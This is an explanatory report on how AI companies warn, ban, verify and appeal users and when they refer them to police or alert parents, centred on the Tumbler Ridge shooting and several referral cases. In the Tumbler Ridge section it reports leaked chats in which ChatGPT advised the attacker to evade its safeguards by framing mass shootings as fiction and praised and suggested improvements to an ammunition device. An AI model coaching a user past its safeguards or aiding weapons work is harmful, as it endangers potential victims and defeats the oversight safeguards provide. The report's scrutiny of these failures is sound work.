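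OpenAI uses a milder measure for hacking and biology. According to its help page, if an account sends many requests that automated systems consider risky, OpenAI may run extra checks on every request the account makes to certain models, including requests on unrelated subjects such as cooking or tax. These checks slow the answers and prevent some from arriving. OpenAI says that notices about the checks don't by themselves mean it has found a violation.

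The extra checks end once the account's recent activity no longer meets the criteria and a temporary period has passed, although new risky requests can extend that period. This is a sensible way to treat suspicion, because a student who spent one week on a virology project shouldn't still be under extra checks a year later. OpenAI doesn't make the same promise about violations.

### When companies warn and when they ban at once

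None of the three companies guarantees a warning before every sanction. OpenAI comes closest to a rule for banning without a warning. According to *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, it immediately bans accounts that upload or request CSAM, though it also has a separate procedure for warnings about such material. Otherwise, according to its help page on deactivated accounts, OpenAI warns people about "certain" violations and gives them a chance to correct the problem. Its newer help page adds that discussing a sensitive topic doesn't by itself mean an account will be permanently closed.

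Anthropic detects violations in much the same way. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude. Several can run at once during a conversation, each to detect a different kind of harm. Anthropic also compares uploaded images with databases of known CSAM. It publishes much less about what happens between a flag and a sanction, and it doesn't describe a violation tally like OpenAI's.

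Anthropic's *System trust reporting* lists the company's possible sanctions as a warning, a suspension or termination of access. An Anthropic help article from 2025 states that the company warns users if it believes their prompts break its policy. But a warning may not come before every ban, because Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated violations as only one of several grounds for a ban. Another is creating an account from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, where a warning would be of little use because the user can't fix the problem by behaving better.

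*Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post for software developers, quotes a firmer sentence from another Anthropic help page: "We will provide a warning before suspension." The post argues that this isn't a general guarantee, because the page covers only moderation and reports of abuse. That reading seems right, but an ordinary user who found the sentence could understandably rely on it.

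On paper, Google's process is the gentlest of the three, because it starts with a notice and may lead to restrictions after repeated violations. Judging by its page, Google would send the man in the threatening note case a notice, while OpenAI and Anthropic could either warn him or ban him immediately.

| Company | Warning or notice | Immediate ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Warns first for certain violations | For CSAM, and possible for help with violence and other egregious acts |
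| Anthropic | Warns if it believes prompts break the policy, but not necessarily before a ban | Possible |
| Google | Notifies the user of confirmed violations | Not described |

### Identity checks

A ban is less effective if the company can't recognise a banned user who returns. Anthropic has started asking some users for identification, according to Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a saved comparison of two versions of Anthropic's help page. It may ask when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. The user has to show a physical passport, driving licence or identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept scans or student cards.

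An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them to its own systems or train models on them. The help page also lists possible reasons why Anthropic might ban an account after the user verifies their identity, including being under 18, which an identity document would show.

OpenAI requires some users to prove their identity or age and may deactivate an account until they do. Customers in Italy have 60 days to complete an age check. Someone can lose an account this way without misusing it, so the requirement is a condition of access and shouldn't count as a sanction.

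In 2025 OpenAI also introduced identity checks for organisations that use its API. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) quotes one specialist who compared them to the "know your customer" rules that cryptocurrency firms follow to prevent money laundering. Another pointed out that OpenAI was verifying the organisation, not its individual users. So if the dismissed man used a chatbot that another firm had built on OpenAI's model, OpenAI might know who ran the firm but not who he was.

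### Businesses and their customers

OpenAI partly addresses this problem with a "safety identifier", a code that a business attaches to each request to show which of its users sent it. The business can produce the code by scrambling the user's email address, so that OpenAI can tell users apart without learning their names. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them.

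Suppose the travel agency's chatbot now runs on an OpenAI model, and one customer keeps asking it how to grow a dangerous bacterium. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. It may first hold back an answer while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident that the customer has violated the policy, it blocks that customer's identifier from its models, while the agency's other customers can keep using the chatbot.

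Without identifiers, OpenAI can only see that the requests come from the agency. If the agency repeatedly reaches a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends it a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole agency loses access to the model. Even with identifiers, the agency can still lose access after repeated violations. It also has to stop blocked customers from opening new accounts with it.

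OpenAI writes that it currently cannot unblock an individual's identifier. A microbiologist whom OpenAI blocked by mistake would stay blocked even if she convinced everyone involved that her questions were legitimate. This is odd, because OpenAI offers appeals to people it has banned from ChatGPT, and blocking one customer of a travel agency is a much smaller decision.

The rules for hacking are more forgiving. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily stop access to its models with strong hacking abilities if suspicious activity exceeds a threshold. If a business uses identifiers for its users, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. OpenAI doesn't mention human review or warnings in that case, although the larger sanction seems to need them more. The restriction lasts seven days, but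 a business can ask support to restore its access sooner.

Some businesses have an agreement under which OpenAI doesn't retain their data. OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests from these businesses, sometimes in the middle of an answer, presumably because it keeps no record to review later.

Not all developers accept that they should answer for their customers. In *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer complained that the company shuts developers off with "no information flow, no dialog". The developer thought the model should refuse the bad request and OpenAI should leave the business alone. The complaint is too sweeping as a description of OpenAI's published process, which includes warning emails and a period for fixing the problem. Refusals alone also wouldn't stop a customer from repeatedly rewording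 a request, and only the business can close that customer's account.

### Notice and appeal

OpenAI "may notify" a user of the details and reasons when it imposes a sanction. Its emails about warnings, suspensions and closures each contain an appeal link. A user with two sanctions must use the link for the one they want reviewed. A user who can't find the email about a warning or a closure can appeal through a form instead. OpenAI asks for the account ID, an explanation of why the user thinks the decision was wrong, and the dates of any suspected break-in, since someone who stole the password may have been responsible for the misuse.

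According to the 2024 report, a human reads appeals against account closures, and the company reverses the closure if the appeal succeeds. The company also warns that misusing the complaints process, for example by sending clearly unfounded notices, can lead to action. In the EU, the DSA gives people further ways to challenge certain decisions, including out-of-court settlement.

To appeal a ban, Anthropic users log in with the banned account and complete a form, and the company's Safeguards team then investigates. Anthropic's 2025 help article gave an email address for people who thought they had received a warning by mistake. Google includes an appeal link in its restriction notices.

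If OpenAI closed the dismissed man's account, he would have to know that the note was the reason before he could argue that he was drunk and angry and never meant to send it. The argument might still fail, since asking for a threatening note breaks the rules either way.

Many users complain that they don't know how a flagged conversation leads to a penalty. In *Account banned with no warning, no explanation*, a person who had used OpenAI's models since the GPT-3 trial described losing access, appealing, and waiting for an answer with no view of the process. According to the campaign site No AI Lockout, Anthropic banned a paying Claude user in California. His family says the notice cited suspicious signals and the usage policy but didn't identify the rule he had broken or what he had done. He appealed and wrote several more times over three or four weeks. Anthropic refused to reinstate him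 in its final reply, which the site quotes as citing "a violation of our Usage Policy".

These accounts are one-sided, and people who deserved their bans have a reason to leave out the worst part. The quoted reply is better evidence than the rest of the story because it shows what Anthropic finally told him. It gives a general reason for the ban but doesn't cite a specific rule, so he would have struggled to contest the ban even with a good defence.

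OpenAI mostly responds to such complaints by saying where to send them. When a user protested on its forum about an unexplained rejection, in *Account Deactivated*, OpenAI replied that appeals need information about the particular account and that nobody can review them safely in public. That is a good reason not to discuss someone's chats on a forum, but it doesn't explain why the private email can't state which rule the user broke.

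Companies have a reason to keep their thresholds secret, since revealing them could help people avoid detection, but that doesn't justify hiding which rule a user broke. OpenAI could tell the dismissed man, "We closed your account because you asked for help threatening a person," without revealing anything about its detection methods.

Giving users a reason for a ban would help even when the company is at fault. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a computer science student wrote that OpenAI had banned him on 5 June 2026, in the same period as a group of users it later emailed to admit that it had "incorrectly deactivated" their accounts. He had appealed for days without an answer. He believed the same error had caused his ban, but he couldn't show this without a stated reason.

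## Why did OpenAI ban the Tumbler Ridge attacker but not call the police?

OpenAI says the attacker's conversations broke its rules but didn't meet its test for a referral to the police. The company has confirmed most of the sequence of events. There is still dispute over who inside OpenAI made the decision and whether the test was sensible.

### The ban and the attack

In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from British Columbia, described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). An automated system flagged the account. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy later explained that reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police (O'Leary,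 2026). They found a violation, and OpenAI banned the account, but it made no referral because the reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning".

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. At least 25 other people were injured.

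OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, the force confirmed (MCAC, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). Once the attacker's name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. Its system for catching banned users who come back, including those banned over violence, had missed her. OpenAI gave the police the second account too.

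Some of what she and ChatGPT wrote has since leaked. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two magazine articles about the chats, at least one of them based on unnamed sources. They report that ChatGPT advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. It also reportedly called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute", and later suggested improvements. OpenAI's reviewers could have read these exchanges in June 2025 if they came from her first account, but if they came from her second, OpenAI did not know that they were from someone it had banned.

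### Who made the decision?

According to the Journal's unnamed sources, about a dozen employees debated the case. Some thought the chats pointed to possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral, but O'Leary's letter doesn't mention any disagreement.

In an April 2026 complaint, the family of a 12-year-old badly injured in the attack alleges that the system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes thirty more complaints from September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP. They say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris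 Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approved the decision.

One complaint makes the claim about Lehane and Altman "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove from direct knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part.

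| Claim about June 2025 | Where it comes from | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account | OpenAI | Admitted |
| Some employees wanted to tell the police | The Wall Street Journal and the lawsuits | Admits only that it considered a referral |
| Investigators found a credible threat to real people | The lawsuits | Says the case did not meet its test |
| Lehane or his team overruled the investigators | The lawsuits | Denied |
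| Altman approved the decision | The lawsuits | Not addressed in the statement that Bond quotes |

The answer affects what OpenAI would need to fix. If investigators wanted a referral and executives overruled them, a better test wouldn't help much, because the executives could overrule its result too. If the reviewers applied the test they had, OpenAI would need a better test. Both explanations may be too simple, since a dozen people can disagree in good faith about what counts as credible.

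### The letter to Minister Solomon

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, and other ministers met OpenAI on 24 February 2026. Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that Solomon said afterwards the ministers were disappointed to hear no substantial new safety measures. Fortune (2026) reports that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would make changes itself if OpenAI didn't do so very quickly. O'Leary's letter is dated two days after the meeting.

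She writes that OpenAI has made its referral criteria "more flexible". The new criteria allow for a user who may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. The old ones evidently relied heavily on those details. Suppose one user writes that he will take his uncle's rifle to his old school on Friday, and another writes for days about shooting people but never mentions a place or a date. The first would have met the old criteria, while the second probably would have met only the new ones, if any.

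OpenAI has changed how much evidence reviewers need before they can call a risk imminent, but has hardly changed the wording of the test. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the old criteria required a "credible and imminent" risk of serious physical harm, and the current test is an "imminent and credible" risk.

O'Leary also states that under the new rules OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to police if it discovered the account today. This is a big concession, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it because the company hasn't published the criteria. OpenAI also already knew about the attack when it made the statement. A fairer test would be to give reviewers the June 2025 chats mixed in with similar ones from harmless users, without telling them which were which.

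OpenAI seems to have started work on the looser test before the attack. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* presented the test as a new promise, but O'Leary writes that OpenAI had started refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". O'Leary doesn't mention in the letter whether anyone rechecked the users OpenAI had already banned for violence. If the new criteria were in use before February, rechecking those bans might have led to a referral in time.

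O'Leary made four commitments, none with a deadline:

1. **Improve the referral criteria with the Canadian government and experts, and be open about reports to the police.** The total of 200-odd referrals that OpenAI has since published is some of the openness it promised, but it doesn't show how many cases involved Canada.
2. **Set up direct contacts with Canadian police.** The RCMP could confirm this in a sentence.
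3. **Direct users in distress to help in their own country or region.** A researcher in Canada could check this by testing which helplines ChatGPT suggests.
4. **Get better at catching banned users who return, starting with the most dangerous, and review the thresholds for flagging violence.** OpenAI's stated policy on closing linked accounts is no evidence of how many it catches. Even a count of the returning users it caught would leave out the ones it missed.

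Engadget said it was unclear whether the changes would apply outside Canada. OpenAI's April post on community safety suggests that they do, because it gives the referral test without limiting it to any country.

### Why the ban didn't reduce the danger

OpenAI used its heaviest sanction when it banned the attacker's account, and it apparently had no option between a ban and a call to the police. Today it might also have alerted a parent, if one had linked an account to the attacker's. She had told ChatGPT that she was a minor, according to the judge in the California lawsuits.

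The ban also made it harder to get the evidence that the old test required. Someone who fantasises about an attack may not choose a place and date until months later. After June 2025, OpenAI could no longer learn from the first account whether the attacker had done so. She kept using ChatGPT through the second account, so the company may well have been storing the details its reviewers had looked for and not found, without knowing they were hers.

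After banning the attacker, OpenAI could have searched for new accounts of hers for, say, a year, and reconsidered a referral as soon as it found one. Leaving her first account open to watch her would have been a poor solution, because ChatGPT would have kept answering her. O'Leary's fourth commitment would make such searches possible, but she doesn't promise that OpenAI will reconsider a referral when it finds a new account.

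The word "imminent" is also a problem, because the attack came eight months after the ban. If imminent means within days or weeks, the reviewers may have applied the old test correctly and still left the police without a warning they needed. The new test keeps the word, so it would cover a case like this only if reviewers are willing to call a risk imminent without knowing when an attack might happen.

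A referral might not have prevented the attack. According to the Journal, local police had already visited the attacker's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed guns from it. That history is also the best argument for a referral, because OpenAI presumably didn't know about the guns and the police, as far as is known, didn't know about the chats. A reviewer at OpenAI might have taken several days of gun violence scenarios for dark fiction, but an officer who had helped remove the guns would probably have taken them more seriously.

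### OpenAI's reasons and the replies

OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause people and their families. Police could turn up at the home of a boy who writes horror stories, and a visit to someone in a mental health crisis can go badly. Violence is hard to predict from text, and O'Leary adds that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products, so even a low rate of mistaken reports could affect many of them.

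Solomon replied that Canadians expect AI companies to pass on credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wanted a national threshold for when companies must alert the authorities, so that the decision wouldn't be left to each company. The families replied that OpenAI's own trained investigators had already weighed the risk and wanted to call the police.

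The risk of over-reporting is a good reason not to send every flag to the police, but a much weaker reason not to refer this account, because reviewers had read the chats, the company had banned the user, and about a dozen employees had argued over what to do. Very few flags can get that much scrutiny. Privacy was still a reason not to refer the account, since giving someone's chats to the police is a bigger intrusion than having OpenAI's staff read them. But OpenAI now says it would refer this account, so it has in effect accepted that privacy shouldn't have prevented a referral.

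### Apologies, lawsuits and inquiries

In April 2026 Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. The parents of a critically wounded girl had already sued the company in March, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). In late April seven families sued in federal court in California, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. The thirty complaints in September came from people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, and brought the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

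Eby blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Later that month, British Columbia itself sued OpenAI over its failure to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are and where courts can more easily compel evidence (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). That is true of the shooting, but it is less convincing for the decision not to call the police, which OpenAI presumably made at its headquarters in California. OpenAI is also resisting a demand for evidence in British Columbia, where it has asked a court to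 review the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents for an investigation (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

A coroner's inquest will also publicly review how the nine people, including the attacker, died. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports that it will examine the part AI played. In Tumbler RidgeLines' *Chief coroner declares inquest, though details are still scarce*, the chief coroner says the inquest can look at events from years earlier, but that his office usually waits for the police to finish investigating. He also said he can't compel OpenAI to take part, according to *B.C. Orders Coroner's Inquest Into Tumbler Ridge Mass Shooting* from the news aggregator Particle.news.

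The chats should become public sooner, because on 3 December 2026 the California judge ordered their release on 8 December. OpenAI had argued against release, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and a US law on electronic communications, but the judge noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. She allowed only narrow redactions, including of tactical advice and guidance on making weapons. Readers should be able to judge whether the attacker had mentioned a target or a date by June 2025, though the redactions may hide some of what the attacker wrote about means. The order covers the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT but not OpenAI's internal records, so the release won't show who decided against calling the police.

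## When does a company report a user to the police or alert a parent?

OpenAI reports a user to the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". None of its main competitors seems to publish a test that specific. They mostly reserve the right to report users without explaining when they would. Alerts to parents and friends have separate triggers, and OpenAI treats suicidal users differently from users who threaten someone else.

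### The published tests

OpenAI's test for reporting a user to the police requires a danger that is imminent, credible and to someone other than the user. If a man writes that he'd like to strangle whoever invented the leaf blower, the threat fails the test because it isn't credible. If a woman writes in January that she will poison her sister at a wedding in October, she may well mean it, but October isn't imminent in the ordinary sense. OpenAI hasn't published how many days or weeks it counts as imminent, so it's hard to tell whether it would report her.

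OpenAI's wording has become firmer. In August 2025 it wrote that it "may refer" a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In its April 2026 post, it wrote "we notify law enforcement". The newer sentence also drops "serious physical", so taken literally it would cover a planned fraud. The omission is probably accidental, since the post is about violence.

If a company publishes its test, a would-be attacker can read it and leave out the date. The more flexible criteria in O'Leary's letter account for this, but reviewers applying them have to guess more.

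Anthropic has no comparable test for violence. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, complains that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly they decide, what threshold they use, or what happens to the conversations the company doesn't report.

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, is even vaguer. Under its May 2026 guidelines, it may permanently ban users or report them to the police "in serious cases". ConductAtlas' *Law Enforcement Referral and Permanent Ban* objects that the company doesn't define a serious case or describe any notice or appeal. The word "or" is also odd, because someone planning a murder should presumably be both banned and reported.

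Meta's terms, which ConductAtlas also quotes, allow it to share information with the police when it believes this is reasonably necessary for purposes that include preventing death, dealing with fraud and protecting Meta itself. Google and Microsoft have general privacy terms that allow them to disclose data to protect people from serious harm. Those terms cover email and cloud storage as well as chatbots, and they don't specify which conversations with Gemini or Copilot would lead to a police report.

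| Company | Published position on reporting threats | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reports an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Commitment |
| Anthropic | No published threshold for violence | Reserved right |
| Meta | May share information when reasonably necessary, including to prevent death | Reserved right |
| Character.AI | May report "serious cases", which it doesn't define | Reserved right |
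| Google and Microsoft | General privacy terms allow disclosure to prevent serious harm | Reserved right |
| xAI | No specific test that seems to be public | Unclear |

### Referrals and government data requests

The rules are much stricter when the police request a user's data than when the company volunteers it. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), US police need a warrant or its equivalent to read a user's chats. For other data, such as the name on the account, a subpoena may be enough. OpenAI hands over only what the order specifies, and it tells the user beforehand unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. For users in most of Europe, its Irish subsidiary requires an order that a judge has authorised under Irish law.

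Police can request data without a warrant in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. But the officer has to describe the emergency, explain why there is no time to get a warrant, and show how the data would help prevent the harm.

None of this applies to a referral. OpenAI chooses what to send, no judge reviews it first, and the promise to notify users covers only government demands. The same chat can therefore reach the same detective with or without a warrant, depending on whether the police demanded it or OpenAI volunteered it. That isn't necessarily sinister, since a neighbour who overhears a threat can also call the police without a warrant, though a neighbour doesn't have two years of that person's private conversations on file. In a referral, only OpenAI's own test and reviewers limit what the police see.

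A referral can also lead to a data request. Police who receive a short extract can ask OpenAI to preserve the rest for 90 days, with the option of another 90, while they apply for a warrant.

### OpenAI's 200 referrals

Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI published almost nothing about the more than 200 referrals it made that quarter beyond the total. It didn't disclose which countries or agencies received them, how many involved a threat to a particular person, how many led to an arrest, or how many it had made in earlier quarters.

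According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in February, which works out at roughly one referral for every 4.5 million weekly users. This ratio doesn't show whether OpenAI reports too many people or too few.

It would help to know how many cases the investigators considered. If they looked closely at 250, they referred most of them, and the earlier choice of which 250 to examine mattered more than the investigators' own decisions. If they looked at 20,000, they declined to refer 19,800, and the public would want to know something about those cases.

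OpenAI received 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026 and made more than 200 referrals in the following three months. The periods differ, and some emergency requests may have been about missing people rather than threats. Still, when someone is in danger, the company seems to make first contact far more often than the police do.

OpenAI says the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and, according to Rijo, links to two news reports as support. One is about a man in Brazil. The other is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, apparently that of the Florida financial analyst who threatened his former girlfriend. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* adds that his plan included places she often went and that his sentence includes two years of electronic monitoring. The detail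 about her movements made the threat more credible even if, as his lawyer said, he never owned a gun.

Readers can learn little about the 200 referrals from either case. Police arrested the Brazilian in June, so that referral must have come before the third quarter. The analyst made his threats in March, so the referral in his case almost certainly did too. Both cases are evidence that a referral can lead to an arrest.

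### The Brazilian case

The Brazilian is a 36-year-old farmer from the state of Espírito Santo. Police accuse him of planning to kill his eight-year-old son to avoid paying child support and say he recorded the details in ChatGPT, according to Correio Braziliense (2026). Rijo adds that the conversations lasted two months and included plans to attack police officers.

OpenAI passed the records to the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the state's cybercrime police arrested the father. Cruz (2026), in *Suspeito é preso por usar ChatGPT para planejar morte do filho*, also reports that the case went through OpenAI and the FBI. Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho* reports that police arrested him on Friday 19 June, one day before he planned to kill his son.

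If he had told ChatGPT the date, this was about as clear a case as reviewers are likely to get, with a named victim and a deadline. OpenAI's older criteria would probably have covered it too, so it is weak evidence that the more flexible ones work better. It is more worrying that there was only a day to spare. The warning had to pass through the FBI and a ministry before it reached officers who could get to the man, and the boy could have died if either had been slow to respond. OpenAI itself may have acted promptly if the date came up only in June, but it should have acted sooner if he was describing the killing in April.

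The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. These details are thirdhand, because Rijo takes them from a Kyrgyz news site that cites the BBC. The man's lawyer says his client is not guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

The objection is serious because a user's messages can be ambiguous without ChatGPT's replies. A user who writes "Yes, Saturday" could be saying when he plans to kill someone or when the murder in his crime story should happen. The replies might also hurt him, for example if ChatGPT asked whether he was serious and he said he was. They might embarrass OpenAI if ChatGPT helped with the plan, which gives the company a reason to leave them out. But only the lawyer has made this claim, and OpenAI may have had a more innocent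 reason, such as wanting to send police only what they needed to stop an attack.

A user's messages alone can be enough for the police to visit him, but they are a poor basis for a trial. Investigators can also demand the chatbot's replies, but this may be slow for police abroad, and the suspect may be in custody while they wait. OpenAI accepts some foreign orders directly and requires other foreign requests to go through treaties between governments.

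*Quando a IA comunica um crime* (2026), a legal column in the same newspaper, Correio Braziliense, used the case to ask how much privacy people have when they talk to an AI and how much the conversations are worth as evidence. Even a complete chat log would leave the second question open, because it shows what a man wrote but not whether he would have gone through with it.

### Anthropic's two reports to the police

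Two of Anthropic's referrals also became public in 2026. Brinsa summarises the first from reporting by The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, and the second from Gizmodo and The Next Web.

On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned him. He told the Standard that he had been joking. By 4 September the police had not arrested him and he faced no charges.

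Six weeks later, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office. About twenty hours later, she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faced a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

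The delay in San Francisco was about ninety hours. An Anthropic spokesperson called the case "our safeguards process working as intended", but a man who really had bought a rifle on Friday could have been outside the office on Monday morning. Anthropic could at least warn its own guards in the meantime, whereas a sheriff's office or a former girlfriend would have had no warning. In Florida, at least twenty hours passed between the first threat and the arrest, though the deputies, rather than Anthropic, may have been responsible for some of that time.

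Unlike a user who says he was joking, one who says she was writing in a diary may not be denying that she meant what she wrote, only that she meant anyone to read it. People write terrible things in diaries to get them out of their heads, but some also use diaries to plan. Anthropic's reviewers had to decide before they could hear either explanation. Asking the users what they meant might have exposed a joke, but it would also have warned anyone who was serious.

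The outcomes are a poor way to judge the referrals. The San Francisco man may have been dangerous even though nobody charged him, and the woman's arrest doesn't prove that she would have shot anyone. Local police and prosecutors, as well as the messages themselves, probably contributed to the different outcomes.

Both users named a target and claimed to have a gun, but neither mentioned a date in the messages that Brinsa describes. So Anthropic apparently doesn't need a date before it calls the police. Two cases don't support much more than that, and the first was unusual because the company was judging a threat against its own chief executive. It had good reason to worry, since days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. It isn't clear that Anthropic would have called the police if the same words had been about a shop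 owner. The Florida case is some evidence that it would, although the target there was a sheriff's office, which isn't an ordinary target either.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

When a conversation worries a reviewer but doesn't justify calling the police, OpenAI can sometimes contact someone closer to the user. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to their teenager's, though they can't read the chats. If automated systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents by email, text message, push notification or all three, sharing only the information they need to keep the teenager safe.

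The alert to parents about a teenager's ban for violence is separate and dates from July 2026, according to *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI is also working on alerts for when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026).

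The company sends the distress alert when a teenager seems distressed, and the violence alert when it sanctions the teenager. A fifteen-year-old who frightens a reviewer may therefore trigger neither alert if they show no distress and don't break the rules badly enough for a ban. The planned alert for paused accounts should narrow that gap.

A parent often knows things that a reviewer can't, such as that there is a shotgun in the garage or that her son's English class is writing horror stories this month. She can talk to him the same evening and help him appeal a mistaken ban. A ban can disrupt a teenager's learning as well as his entertainment. According to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week.

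A parent may also be the person harming the child. Suppose a girl writes that she wants to kill her stepfather because he beats her, and the linked account is his. Keeping the alert short wouldn't protect her much, because learning that OpenAI banned her for violence may be enough to provoke him. A child protection service would be a far better contact.

OpenAI can't alert the parents of many teenagers because their accounts aren't linked to a parent's. Its age prediction system can guess that a user is under 18 and apply the limits for teenagers, but it can't identify the user's parents. A teenager with something to hide also has good reason to use an unlinked account.

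OpenAI's trusted contact scheme for adults covers only self-harm. If an adult threatens his brother, OpenAI has nobody to contact except the police. Extending the scheme to threats against others would be awkward because the trusted contact might be the brother, or a friend who was planning to help carry out the threat.

### Self-harm

OpenAI's referral test leaves out people who are a danger only to themselves. When a user seems suicidal, ChatGPT gives details of local crisis services and encourages the person to contact a professional or someone they trust. In the most serious cases, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT tells them to seek emergency help. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

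OpenAI is less willing to leave the decision to a child than to an adult. In September 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would try to contact the parents of a suicidal user under 18, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent.

The main argument against reporting users to the police is that people would stop telling chatbots about their crises. A woman who has thought about suicide every night for a month may tell a chatbot because she believes it can't send anyone to her door. If she learns that it can, she may tell nobody, and then she won't see the crisis line number the chatbot would have shown her. Armed officers are also often the wrong people to send to someone in despair. The argument is weaker when a user threatens someone else, because the potential victim never agreed to take the risk.

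The argument against not calling the police about suicidal users is that some people will die whom a visit might have saved. OpenAI presumably accepts that risk, as do crisis lines that promise confidentiality, though many of them make an exception when a caller is about to die. Alerting a trusted contact is a reasonable compromise for users who named one in advance, but isolated people are less likely to have someone to name.

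Self-harm and harm to others also overlap. A father who writes that he will drive into a river with his children in the car is a danger to them as well as to himself, so he could meet the test for a police referral. It is harder to judge a man who writes only that he wants to end it all and that his wife will be sorry. A reviewer would have to decide whether he is expressing grief or making a threat, and that decision would determine whether the company shows him a helpline number or refers him to the police.

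### What the law permits and requires

In the United States, companies must report CSAM they become aware of, but they may report threats and generally don't have to. The main statute, section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code, bars companies that carry or store the public's electronic messages from disclosing their contents, with some exceptions. One exception allows a company to give contents to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay.

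Congress wrote the original law in 1986, and it's unclear whether the law covers conversations with a chatbot. If it doesn't, the company is freer to report users, though its own privacy promises and other laws would still limit it.

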